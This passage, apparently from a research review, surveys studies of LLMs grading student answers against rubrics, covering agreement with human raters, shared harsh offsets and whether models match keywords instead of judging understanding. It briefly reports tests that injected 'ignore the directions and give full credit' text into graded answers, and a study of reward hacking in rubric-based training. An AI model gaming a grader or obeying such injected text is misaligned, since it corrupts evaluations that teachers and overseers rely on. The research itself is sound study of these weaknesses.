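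Agreement also varied by skill. In the first round, it was high for skills that leave explicit evidence in the solution, such as using constant downward acceleration (0.90 with GPT-4o included), and low for those that need more interpretation. Four skills appear in both rubrics under similar names, which allows a rough comparison of their ICCs:

| Skill | Instructors, first rubric | With GPT-4o, first rubric | Instructors, checklist | With GPT-4o, checklist |
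|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting vectors | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Extracting information | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Identifying principles | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.89–0.92 |
| Mathematical procedures | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.43–0.46 |

The criterion for identifying principles gives the strongest support for precise wording. The first rubric required a clear statement of the principle behind each step, and graders could easily disagree about what was clear. The checklist gives points for recognizing that the acceleration is g vertically and zero horizontally. This is easier to see in a student's work, but it rewards using the right accelerations rather than explaining the method well.

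Precise wording doesn't always produce high agreement. The checklist gives one point for solving a quadratic equation correctly, which leaves little room for interpretation, yet agreement on mathematical procedures was the lowest of the six skills. To award that point, GPT-4o has to read the handwriting and check the algebra, and a clearer rubric doesn't help with either task.

### 103 criteria in economics and medicine

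*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) tested far more criteria, using 631 answers in German by students who had searched the web before writing. Economics students argued questions such as whether to use personalized nudges to save energy, and medical students discussed cases such as a spider bite that caused circulatory problems.

Two to five people had rated each answer. The team replaced one person's ratings with a model's and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha for the group. For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt kept alpha the same or raised it.

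This is a best-case result, because the team tried about 50 combinations on each task, and more on the nudging task, then picked the best one for each criterion using the same answers it had tested them on. It could also choose which person to replace. Of all the replacements tested, only 14.6% kept agreement as high or raised it.

Baumartz and colleagues saw no difference between formal, structural and subject-specific criteria. Their published tables give these counts:

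| Kind of criterion | Examples | Agreement not lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Serious attempt, refers to the problem, reaches a conclusion | 9 of 16 |
| Structural | Coherence, number of arguments | 11 of 12 |
| Subject-specific | Sound economic argument, correct diagnosis, suitable treatment | 64 of 67 |
| Total calculated from the other criteria | – | 7 of 8 |

The formal criteria look worst, although most of them can be judged without subject knowledge. Six of their seven failures come from one criterion, whether the student made a serious attempt. On seven of the eight tasks, the models rated every answer as a serious attempt, whereas human raters answered no about 6% of the time. Without this criterion, the formal criteria passed in 7 of 8 cases, which supports the team's conclusion.

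But the test is also easier to pass when people disagree. On 37 criteria, the human raters reached an alpha of about 0.67 or more, a common minimum for tentative conclusions. A model could replace a person without lowering agreement on 29 of these (78%), compared with 62 of the other 66 (94%). In the nudging task, the raters' alpha for "reaches a conclusion" was 0.035, apparently because one of them applied the criterion differently. Replacing a human rater with a model raised it to as much as 0.471. Vague wording can cause this kind of disagreement, so it could make a criterion more likely to pass. The count of 91 is therefore weak evidence of which wordings help a model grade well.

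### A concrete criterion with poor agreement

*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) used nine criteria, all with the same generic scale from 1 ("Very poor") to 10 ("Excellent"). Experienced English teachers scored 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language, and GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B then scored the same reviews.

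The models came closest to the human scores on source selection, citation, grammar and vocabulary. They did worst on connectors, although that criterion is worded quite concretely and lists examples such as "because" and "however". The table shows average scores when the models judged each criterion in a separate prompt. The human column averages the scores of the three assessors who scored the most essays.

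| Criterion | Humans | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of sources | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Integration and citation | 6.9 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Introduction, body and conclusion | 7.4 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Logical structure | 7.5 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| Content and clarity | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Flow of ideas | 7.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Use of connectors | 7.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
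| Grammar and sentences | 7.4 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Academic vocabulary | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 6.8 |

The wording describes what to look at but doesn't specify how good it must be for a 7. One assessor gave scores of 7 and 8 with the same comment, "Appropriate use of connectors", so that assessor may have started at about 7 for an essay with no particular problem. The models may start lower. They noted at least one problem in every comment, whereas two of the three assessors did so in about 60% of theirs.

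GPT-4o's QWK with each assessor on connectors was below 0.10, but the offset explains much of this low agreement. By the formula that relates QWK to correlation, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of roughly 0.2 with those of two assessors, about the same as the correlation between those two. People therefore also found the criterion hard to score consistently, despite its concrete wording.

### Offsets that different models share

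All three models scored connectors lowest on average, or tied for lowest, while the humans scored them about the same as most other criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied such shared errors in newer models. It compared three LLMs with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted score and write no text.

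On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. One dataset was a sample of 258 learner essays from ELLIPSE, where the average QWK was 0.38 among Jev and the three LLMs, but only 0.18 between these judges and the labels. The table shows their offsets from the average human rating on a five-point scale:

| Criterion | Jev | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
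|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.36 | −0.26 | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Syntax | −0.83 | −0.91 | −0.53 | −0.83 |
| Vocabulary | −1.08 | −0.99 | −0.58 | −0.98 |
| Phraseology | −1.14 | −1.16 | −0.56 | −1.12 |
| Grammar | −1.54 | −1.71 | −0.76 | −1.35 |
| Conventions | −1.12 | −1.22 | −0.46 | −0.99 |

All four judges were mildest on cohesion and harshest on grammar, much as Llama 3.1 70B was in Kucia and colleagues' experiments. But in the literature reviews, the models' scores differed more from the human scores on connectors than on grammar. Models therefore don't seem to score each quality of writing with a fixed harshness. How far their scores fall above or below human scores also depends on the human raters, the essays and how the criterion defines the quality.

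Raising every Jev score by one level increased its exact matches with the ELLIPSE labels from 13.4% to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% for human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch chose this shift using the same essays, and their labels round half points up, which makes the judges look somewhat harsher than they are. Even so, most of the gap in exact matches between Jev and human raters came from Jev's consistently low scoring.

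Combining several models doesn't remove an offset that they share. In this study, the median score of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge's score. The offsets also remained when the LLMs judged the whole rubric at once, when they reasoned for longer, and when they were replaced with more expensive models from the same companies.

### Clearer descriptors or unwritten conventions

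Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria leave out. For example, one criterion for a set of chatbot conversations is "The system is able to recover from errors that it makes." Nearly a quarter of the human ratings were "not applicable", mostly with a note that the chatbot had made no errors. The label is the average of the remaining ratings, so it probably comes mainly from people who noticed an error. Jev abstained on 17 of the 25 conversations and wrongly answered "no" on the other eight. A sentence explaining how to score a conversation without errors might prevent some of these mistakes.

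The convention behind the grammar scores is harder to identify. The ELLIPSE scale describes the top level as native-like, and a model may apply this more literally than the raters did. About 23% of the individual human ratings for grammar were a 4 or 5, but Jev and GPT-5.6 Luna gave none of the 258 essays a 4 or 5.

Existing descriptors don't solve the problem. All the judges in this study had them, and in the experiments by Kucia and colleagues, adding descriptors barely reduced how harshly Llama graded grammar. But those descriptors may omit the convention, so ones that include it could still help.

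The results for the Decider complicate both explanations. It received the same criteria and descriptions as the other judges, yet one version matched 51.0% of the ELLIPSE labels exactly, almost the same rate as the human raters. The criteria and descriptions therefore don't by themselves make a model grade harshly. Rao and Callison-Burch do not explain this result. The Decider's developers fine-tuned it mostly on a large collection of public datasets, and it may have learned from them how people use rating scales.

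If unwritten conventions cause the offsets, giving the model a record of the raters' training should reduce them. Some prompts in the study by Baumartz and colleagues included a transcript of the raters' training session. In the main experiment, prompts with a transcript gave the best result on 10 of the 31 economics criteria, the same number as the plain prompt. The transcript may not have covered the conventions that mattered, and these counts don't measure how much it changed the scores.

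Rao and Callison-Burch propose several tests, including rewording the grammar scale to name observable features instead of native-like writing, and adding example essays for each level. They also suggest having untrained people score the essays with the existing scale. If these readers score the essays as low as the models do, the written scale probably leaves out something the original raters knew. If their scores match those of the original raters, the models probably share a tendency from their training, and only a trial of the reworded scale can show whether clearer descriptors would overcome it.

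## Tests of whether models judge understanding or match answers to rubric labels

A detailed rubric lists signs of understanding, such as a mention of kinetic energy, and a model can detect those signs without working out whether the answer makes sense. Because students who understand the subject usually include the signs and other students usually don't, a model that only looks for them will agree with human graders most of the time. Its agreement with them can't show that it does anything more.

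The argument counts against detailed rubrics in particular only if the same model judges understanding less, and matches answers to rubric labels more, with a long list of signs than with a bare scale.

### Three answers to one science question

Suppose a teacher drops one red-coated sweet into a dish of cold water and another into a dish heated from below. Why does the colour spread faster in the heated dish? The rubric gives one mark for saying that the water particles there have more kinetic energy, and one for saying that they move faster and spread the dye. Three students write:

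- "When it's hot the tiny bits of water jiggle more, so they knock the red stuff around and it gets everywhere sooner."
- "The water particles in the cold dish have more kinetic energy. They move faster and stop the dye from spreading."
- "Warm water rises from the bottom and cooler water sinks, and these currents carry the dye round the dish."

| Answer | Label matching | Rubric applied as intended | Understanding |
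|---|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase without the listed words | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong explanation in the listed words | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct explanation that the rubric omits | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A grader who misgrades the paraphrase or the wrong explanation has misapplied the rubric. But even a grader who applies the rubric perfectly has to give the answer about currents no marks. The student can earn those two marks only with a better rubric or a grader who is allowed to go beyond it.

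Such answers may be rare. In a class of 100, 60 students might give a correct answer using the listed words, 34 might give a wrong answer without them, and the other six might give two answers of each of the three kinds above. A grader who only matched words would misgrade all six and still reach a QWK of 0.87, higher than any model reached in the essay experiments.

Some evidence suggests that agreement hides this kind of difference in practice. *Beyond Agreement* (2024) made controlled changes to essays and checked whether the scores changed. Older BERT-type models agreed with human raters better than prompted LLMs did, but they did not necessarily follow the rubric better. The LLMs' agreement was lower largely because they marked strictly.

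### Keyword rules that scored almost as well as human ones

In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) had the open model Mixtral-8x7B write marking rules for 12 middle-school science questions. They compared these with rules written by human experts, using an F1 score that is 1 when the two sets match completely. Mixtral scored 0.664 when given the human rules for the other 11 questions as examples. The score fell to 0.350 when it also saw up to five graded answers to the question it was writing rules for.

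Many of the new rules named a topic but left out the reasoning. One question asked students to explain how their model (a drawing or description) shows that heating changes the movement of water molecules. Mixtral wrote this rule for it: "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating." A student could satisfy this rule without saying what heating does.

Mixtral then graded 100 answers to each question with different sets of rules:

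| Rules in the prompt | Match with human rules (F1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8% |
| Mixtral's, written after seeing graded answers | 0.350 | 48.4% |
| Mixtral's, written without graded answers | 0.664 | 49.4% |
| Human experts' | 1 | 50.4% |
| Mixtral's, written from the experts' descriptions of each level | 0.752 | 54.6% |

The keyword rules were only one point less accurate than the rules written without graded answers. This fits the argument that rules that ignore the reasoning pick out nearly the same answers as rules that include it. But accuracy varied so much between questions, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, that differences of a few points mean little.

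Other results count against the worry. The shortcuts came from graded examples, while the experts' level descriptions seemed to bring Mixtral's rules closer to the human ones, though this improvement was not statistically significant. Human rules also raised accuracy from 35% to 50%. Neither figure is impressive. The sample had equal numbers of answers at each level, so guessing would get 33% right on questions with three levels and 50% on questions with two.

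The rules a model writes down may also differ from what it does when it grades. The automatic comparison sometimes rejected a sound rule for describing cooling where the human rule described heating.

### Changed wording, empty answers and unusual solutions

In a more direct test, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) changed the answers being graded. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* reports this experiment, which used Qwen 2.5 72B and school science answers from the public SciEntsBank collection. The prompt contained the question, a reference answer and the names of the possible labels, such as "partially correct", but no descriptions of the labels. The experiment therefore tests whether the model matches answers to a reference answer, and provides little evidence about detailed rubrics.

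Paraphrasing the students' answers hardly changed the results, so the model was not simply comparing words. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy the most, but the program that chose the synonyms sometimes changed the meaning. It turned "The motor will go on" into "The alarm will go off", which the model was right to reject. The drop in accuracy therefore includes both correct rejections and mistakes by the model.

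Deng and colleagues also replaced whole answers with a fixed text, such as an instruction to ignore the directions and give full credit, or a claim that the response deserved a high score. Qwen rejected more than 90% of these in every test. Its most revealing mistakes came when the text was the single word "solution", which it marked as correct in 4.6% of cases and partially correct in another 5%. On one question about liquids in two cups, it praised the student for explaining that the masses were equal because the concentrations were equal. The answer contained no explanation, so the model must have drawn it from the question and the reference answer. Models that graded blurred handwriting made a similar mistake when they reported text resembling the reference solution.

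None of these attacks uses a wrong explanation that contains the right words. Resisting an injected instruction is also a different skill from noticing that a student has said the wrong dish has "more kinetic energy."

The evidence is less reassuring for correct answers in unexpected wording. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) reports that students who write poorly get less credit for their physics than they deserve. The systems tested included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, whose prompts contained the experts' scoring scheme. Matching answers to the rubric would produce this pattern if weak writers use fewer of the expected terms, but so would difficulty understanding unclear sentences.

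*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports a problem similar to the one with the answer about currents. Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on a proof's quality rating in 87% of cases, while an LLM agreed with the graduates in 67% and with the undergraduates in 63%. The LLM sometimes compared the student's proof with the instructor's and marked it down for taking a different approach. It also penalized mistakes more harshly and expected students to spell out steps that the course allowed them to skip, so the different approaches explain only part of the gap. Chen and Wan suspected the same problem when GPT-4o, given a list of accepted phrasings, rejected equivalent ones. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) cites earlier physics studies in which models followed a supplied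 rubric or solution without checking the physics.

### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a grader's verdicts can be predicted from the rubric alone, which should not be possible if the grader really judges the answers. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether chatbot answers met the criteria in HealthBench. A second program then tried to predict these verdicts from the wording of each criterion, without seeing the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which chatbot had written the answers, compared with 50% for guessing.

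A perfect grader could also produce this result. Half the criteria might be easy, such as "advises seeing a doctor", and met by 90% of answers, while the other half are hard, such as "gives the correct starting dose", and met by only 10%. A program that predicts "met" for every easy criterion and "not met" for every hard one would then match the grader's verdicts 90% of the time, even though the grader made no mistakes.

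The words that predicted failure fit this explanation. Criteria that the judge marked as unmet were longer on average and more often contained words such as "justification", and justifying advice is probably harder for a chatbot than giving it. One way to check is to predict human verdicts on the same answers from the same criteria. If those verdicts are as predictable as the judge's, the cause lies in the criteria rather than the judge.

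Bagaria and colleagues recognize the problem and ran two further experiments to address it. In one, another small model wrote a pair of answers for each of 493 criteria, one meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. These were the judge's verdicts:

| Verdicts on the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 37.7% |
| Both "satisfied" | 21.7% |
| Both "violated" | 22.7% |
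| Both the wrong way round | 17.8% |

A coin toss would get both verdicts right in 25% of pairs. About 60% of the individual verdicts were correct, so difficulty alone cannot explain the result. The judge often failed to notice whether an answer met the criterion, which makes it a poor grader but doesn't necessarily mean that it matches labels. A judge that gave credit for the right topic would tend to mark both answers "satisfied", but this one did so no more often than it marked both "violated". Some of the pairs may also have been faulty, even though the team inspected them.

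In the other experiment, the answers stayed the same but the criterion was replaced with its opposite. The judge changed its verdict as expected in only 17% of cases for one chatbot's answers and 32% for another's. Most of the time it found that the answer met neither version. This can be right, depending on the wording. For example, if one version requires recommending a drug and the other requires advising against it, an answer that never mentions the drug meets neither.

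### When a checklist rewards the worse answer

A grader can also apply every criterion correctly and still prefer the worse answer if the rubric lists the wrong criteria. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The researchers favoured difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. They then asked models to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a checklist the models had written themselves, or with one written by human experts who had not seen the answers.

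| Model | No rubric | Its own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human checklist required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's checklist tested the calculation, so the model rejected the answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%. In another example, a user wanted code that would translate every possible database query. The model's checklist required particular software tools, so an answer that admitted the task was impossible lost to one that falsely claimed to cover all cases.

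Zhang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how often it occurs. On average, the models' own checklists helped a little. The human checklists helped far more, with gains of 25 to 46 points over no rubric. The selection of pairs probably exaggerates these gains, but they are still hard to reconcile with the idea that detailed rubrics generally lead models to match answers to labels instead of judging them.

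Some errors that remained with the human checklists were the reverse of label matching. In one case, the rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that one answer lacked it but preferred that answer anyway for its better explanation.

### Answers trained to satisfy a rubric

A model in training can learn which phrases earn marks over hundreds of attempts, which students rarely get. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions and rewarded it for every criterion that a grader marked as met. Three stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same criteria as a check.

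With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the trained model increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. The share of newly earned credit that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% at the start to 65% at the end on medical questions, and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

Across all training runs, the team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 33% of them, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 21%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim, which is the clearest case of label matching. In 18%, the grader inferred a claim that the answer never stated, and in 17%, the answer made the claim but left out the reason or qualification. The two graders made these mistakes in similar proportions, though GPT-4o mini made about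 seven times as many as the other grader.

Training with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve the whole problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without a rubric preferred those of the original model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The criteria in these rubrics only added points, so a false or irrelevant sentence did not lower an answer's score.

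Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a rubric can make a model's judgement worse. But the judges without a rubric were also models, and no human graded the answers, so we can't tell which judges were right. The answers also came from a model trained against such rubrics on thousands of questions, which makes the result more relevant to using rubrics as training rewards than to marking exams.

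### Replies to the worry

An examiner might answer that a marking scheme exists to check for listed evidence, whatever the marker suspects about the student's understanding. On this view, the grader correctly gave no marks to the answer about currents, and the rubric is at fault. But this doesn't excuse the other two errors, because an answer doesn't meet a rubric that requires the claim that particles move faster in hot water just by containing the words "particles" and "faster".

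Human markers also give credit for evidence that isn't there, as Rezaei and Lovorn's graders did when they rewarded a fluent essay for sources it never cited. But Chen and Wan's human graders seem to have accepted equivalent answers that the written rubric left out. It is therefore unclear whether people match answers to rubric labels less than models do, so an experiment on label matching needs human markers who use the same rubric.

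The most persuasive reply is that judges also take shortcuts with a bare scale, where the shortcuts are harder to see. Without a rubric, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse than chance on *RubricBench*, probably because they were misled by length and polish. By contrast, Lin found no evidence that judges given the full rubrics for the Taiwanese exam questions preferred longer answers, though this doesn't show that the rubrics were the cause. A written criterion is also easier to correct. A teacher who reads "shows the water molecules before and after heating" can see that it omits the reasoning and add it.

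*SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading for legal answers, states that analytic rubrics written for the task are the strongest way to align automatic graders with human graders, but that no rubric-based judge yet withstands deliberate manipulation.

### Rubrics that separate the sign from the understanding

Adding detail to a rubric can reduce label matching by separating the quality being graded from cues that a model mistakes for it. In *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (2026), a model rated pretest questions on qualities such as whether they required analytical reasoning. It treated "explain" or "why" as evidence of analytical reasoning, even when the question only tested whether students understood a concept. The researchers then revised the rubric to distinguish each quality from its misleading cues and to specify what counted as evidence for each score, and the model's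 ratings moved closer to the human ones.

*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) supplements a checklist with a flexible rubric that credits uncommon but valid solutions. The flexible rubric may also give a lower score than the checklist when each step of a solution looks right but the steps contradict one another.

Another approach makes the model show its evidence before it gives a score. In the method of Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *AutoSCORE*, one call to a model finds the parts of the answer that the rubric mentions and records them in a fixed format. A second call reads the rubric, the answer and this record, and gives the score. The comparison was a single call with the same rubric, on three sets of short answers and one set of essays from ASAP. These are the QWK values for one call and for two:

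| Dataset | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.533 → 0.504 | 0.150 → 0.261 |
| Biology | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.704 → 0.660 | 0.087 → 0.063 |
| English | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.422 → 0.490 | 0.354 → 0.447 |
| Essays | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.428 → 0.575 | 0.135 → 0.193 |

Agreement rose in nine of the twelve cases, including all six on English and essays, where the rubrics have four or five components. In biology, where the grader mostly has to count key elements, two of the three models got worse. Mistakes in the record may be the cause. In 90% of a sample of science answers, the first call agreed with human annotators on whether there was a valid conclusion, but it correctly counted the suggested improvements to the experiment's design in only 72%.

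Higher agreement still doesn't show that the model understood more. A call that searches for listed components could even encourage matching, and the team did not test it on trick answers. But the record does give teachers a way to check a score. In the paper's example, a student suggests two changes to an experiment on stretching plastics: naming the type of plastic and stating the weight on each clamp. The record contains only the second, so a teacher who disagrees with the score can immediately see that the first was left out.

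### A benchmark that labels words without content

The German benchmark in Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026), in *ALICE*, builds the distinction into its scale. It contains 16,572 student answers to 112 questions in science and mathematics. For each science question, experts listed the concepts that an answer should use, such as electrical energy, and annotators chose one level for each concept:

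- No use: the answer mentions neither the term nor anything similar.
- Use without content: the student uses the term but says nothing with it.
- Non-targeted use: the student uses the concept to explain something else.
- Targeted use: the student uses the concept for what the question asks.

Not every question has all four levels. The annotators also scored each answer as a whole, and these scores correlated at 0.785 with the concept scores. So in ordinary classrooms, students who use the right concepts also tend to get the answer right, as the worry about agreement assumes.

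The team's main method matches answers to labels by design. A small language model reads the answer together with one level description at a time and produces a number z for how well they fit. With K levels, the probability of level j is

P(j) = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

and the model chooses the most probable level. Training raises the probability of the level that the human annotator chose. On questions that were not in the training data, the best version reached a macro F1 of 0.60 for concepts. The best model that predicted a level directly, without comparing the descriptions one by one, reached 0.53. Matching can therefore reproduce a good deal of human judgement when a model learns from human choices what counts as a match. The middle levels remained the hardest, and "use without content" is one of them.

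The team also prompted larger models without training them, once with only the names of the levels and once with the full descriptions. The table shows macro F1:

| Model | Whole answer, names → descriptions | Concepts, names → descriptions | Skills, names → descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 → 0.64 | 0.43 → 0.60 | 0.44 → 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 → 0.60 | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
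| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.34 → 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.49 → 0.37 |

The skills are scientific practices such as drawing a conclusion from data. Descriptions helped the two OpenAI models on everything but made both Llama models worse at judging skills. The gains came partly from the descriptions revealing much of the question. Neither prompt contained the question or a sample solution, so a model that saw only the level names had to grade an answer without knowing what the student had been asked. Once the descriptions were in the prompt, adding the question and solution raised GPT-5 mini's scores by at most about 0.02.

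### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have had a model grade the same trick answers with both a generic and a detailed rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with and without a rubric, but the answers came from a model in training and had no human marks. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) had GPT-4o write answers that satisfied a rubric but were poor in ways the rubric did not cover. It did this for two kinds of rubric, with new answers for each, so a difference in scores could come from the answers rather than the rubrics. Periasami and colleagues inserted errors into copies of images, but the graders used only specific rubrics.

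A suitable experiment could start with questions like the one about the dye. For each, teachers would write a correct paraphrase that avoids the rubric's words and a wrong explanation that uses them, and other teachers would confirm which is which without seeing the rubric. The same model would then grade both answers with four rubrics:

- a bare scale;
- general level descriptors;
- a question-specific list of what earns each mark;
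- the same list, with a note that equivalent wording counts and that listed words in a false claim don't.

The reference answer would have to appear in all four prompts or in none, because it contains the signs too.

The useful measure is the average score of the correct paraphrases minus the average score of the wrong explanations. On a two-mark question, a perfect grader would get 2 and a pure word matcher −2. Suppose that, with the bare scale, the paraphrases average 1.5 and the wrong explanations 0.9, a difference of 0.6. If the detailed rubric lowers both averages by 0.3, the difference is unchanged and the model has only become stricter. If the averages instead move to 1.1 and 1.3, the difference falls to −0.2, and the detailed rubric has made the model rely more on matching words and less on meaning.

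Human markers would grade the same answers with the same rubrics. If their difference also shrank, the rubric would be misleading people too. Correct answers that the rubric omits should be counted separately, since a strict marker may be right to reject them. The experiment should also include ordinary student answers, to test whether a rubric can raise agreement on those while worsening the grading of trick answers.

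Real trick answers may already exist, because the annotators of *ALICE* marked which students used a term without content. Researchers could compare those answers with ones that show the same concept in other words, without having to invent student answers.
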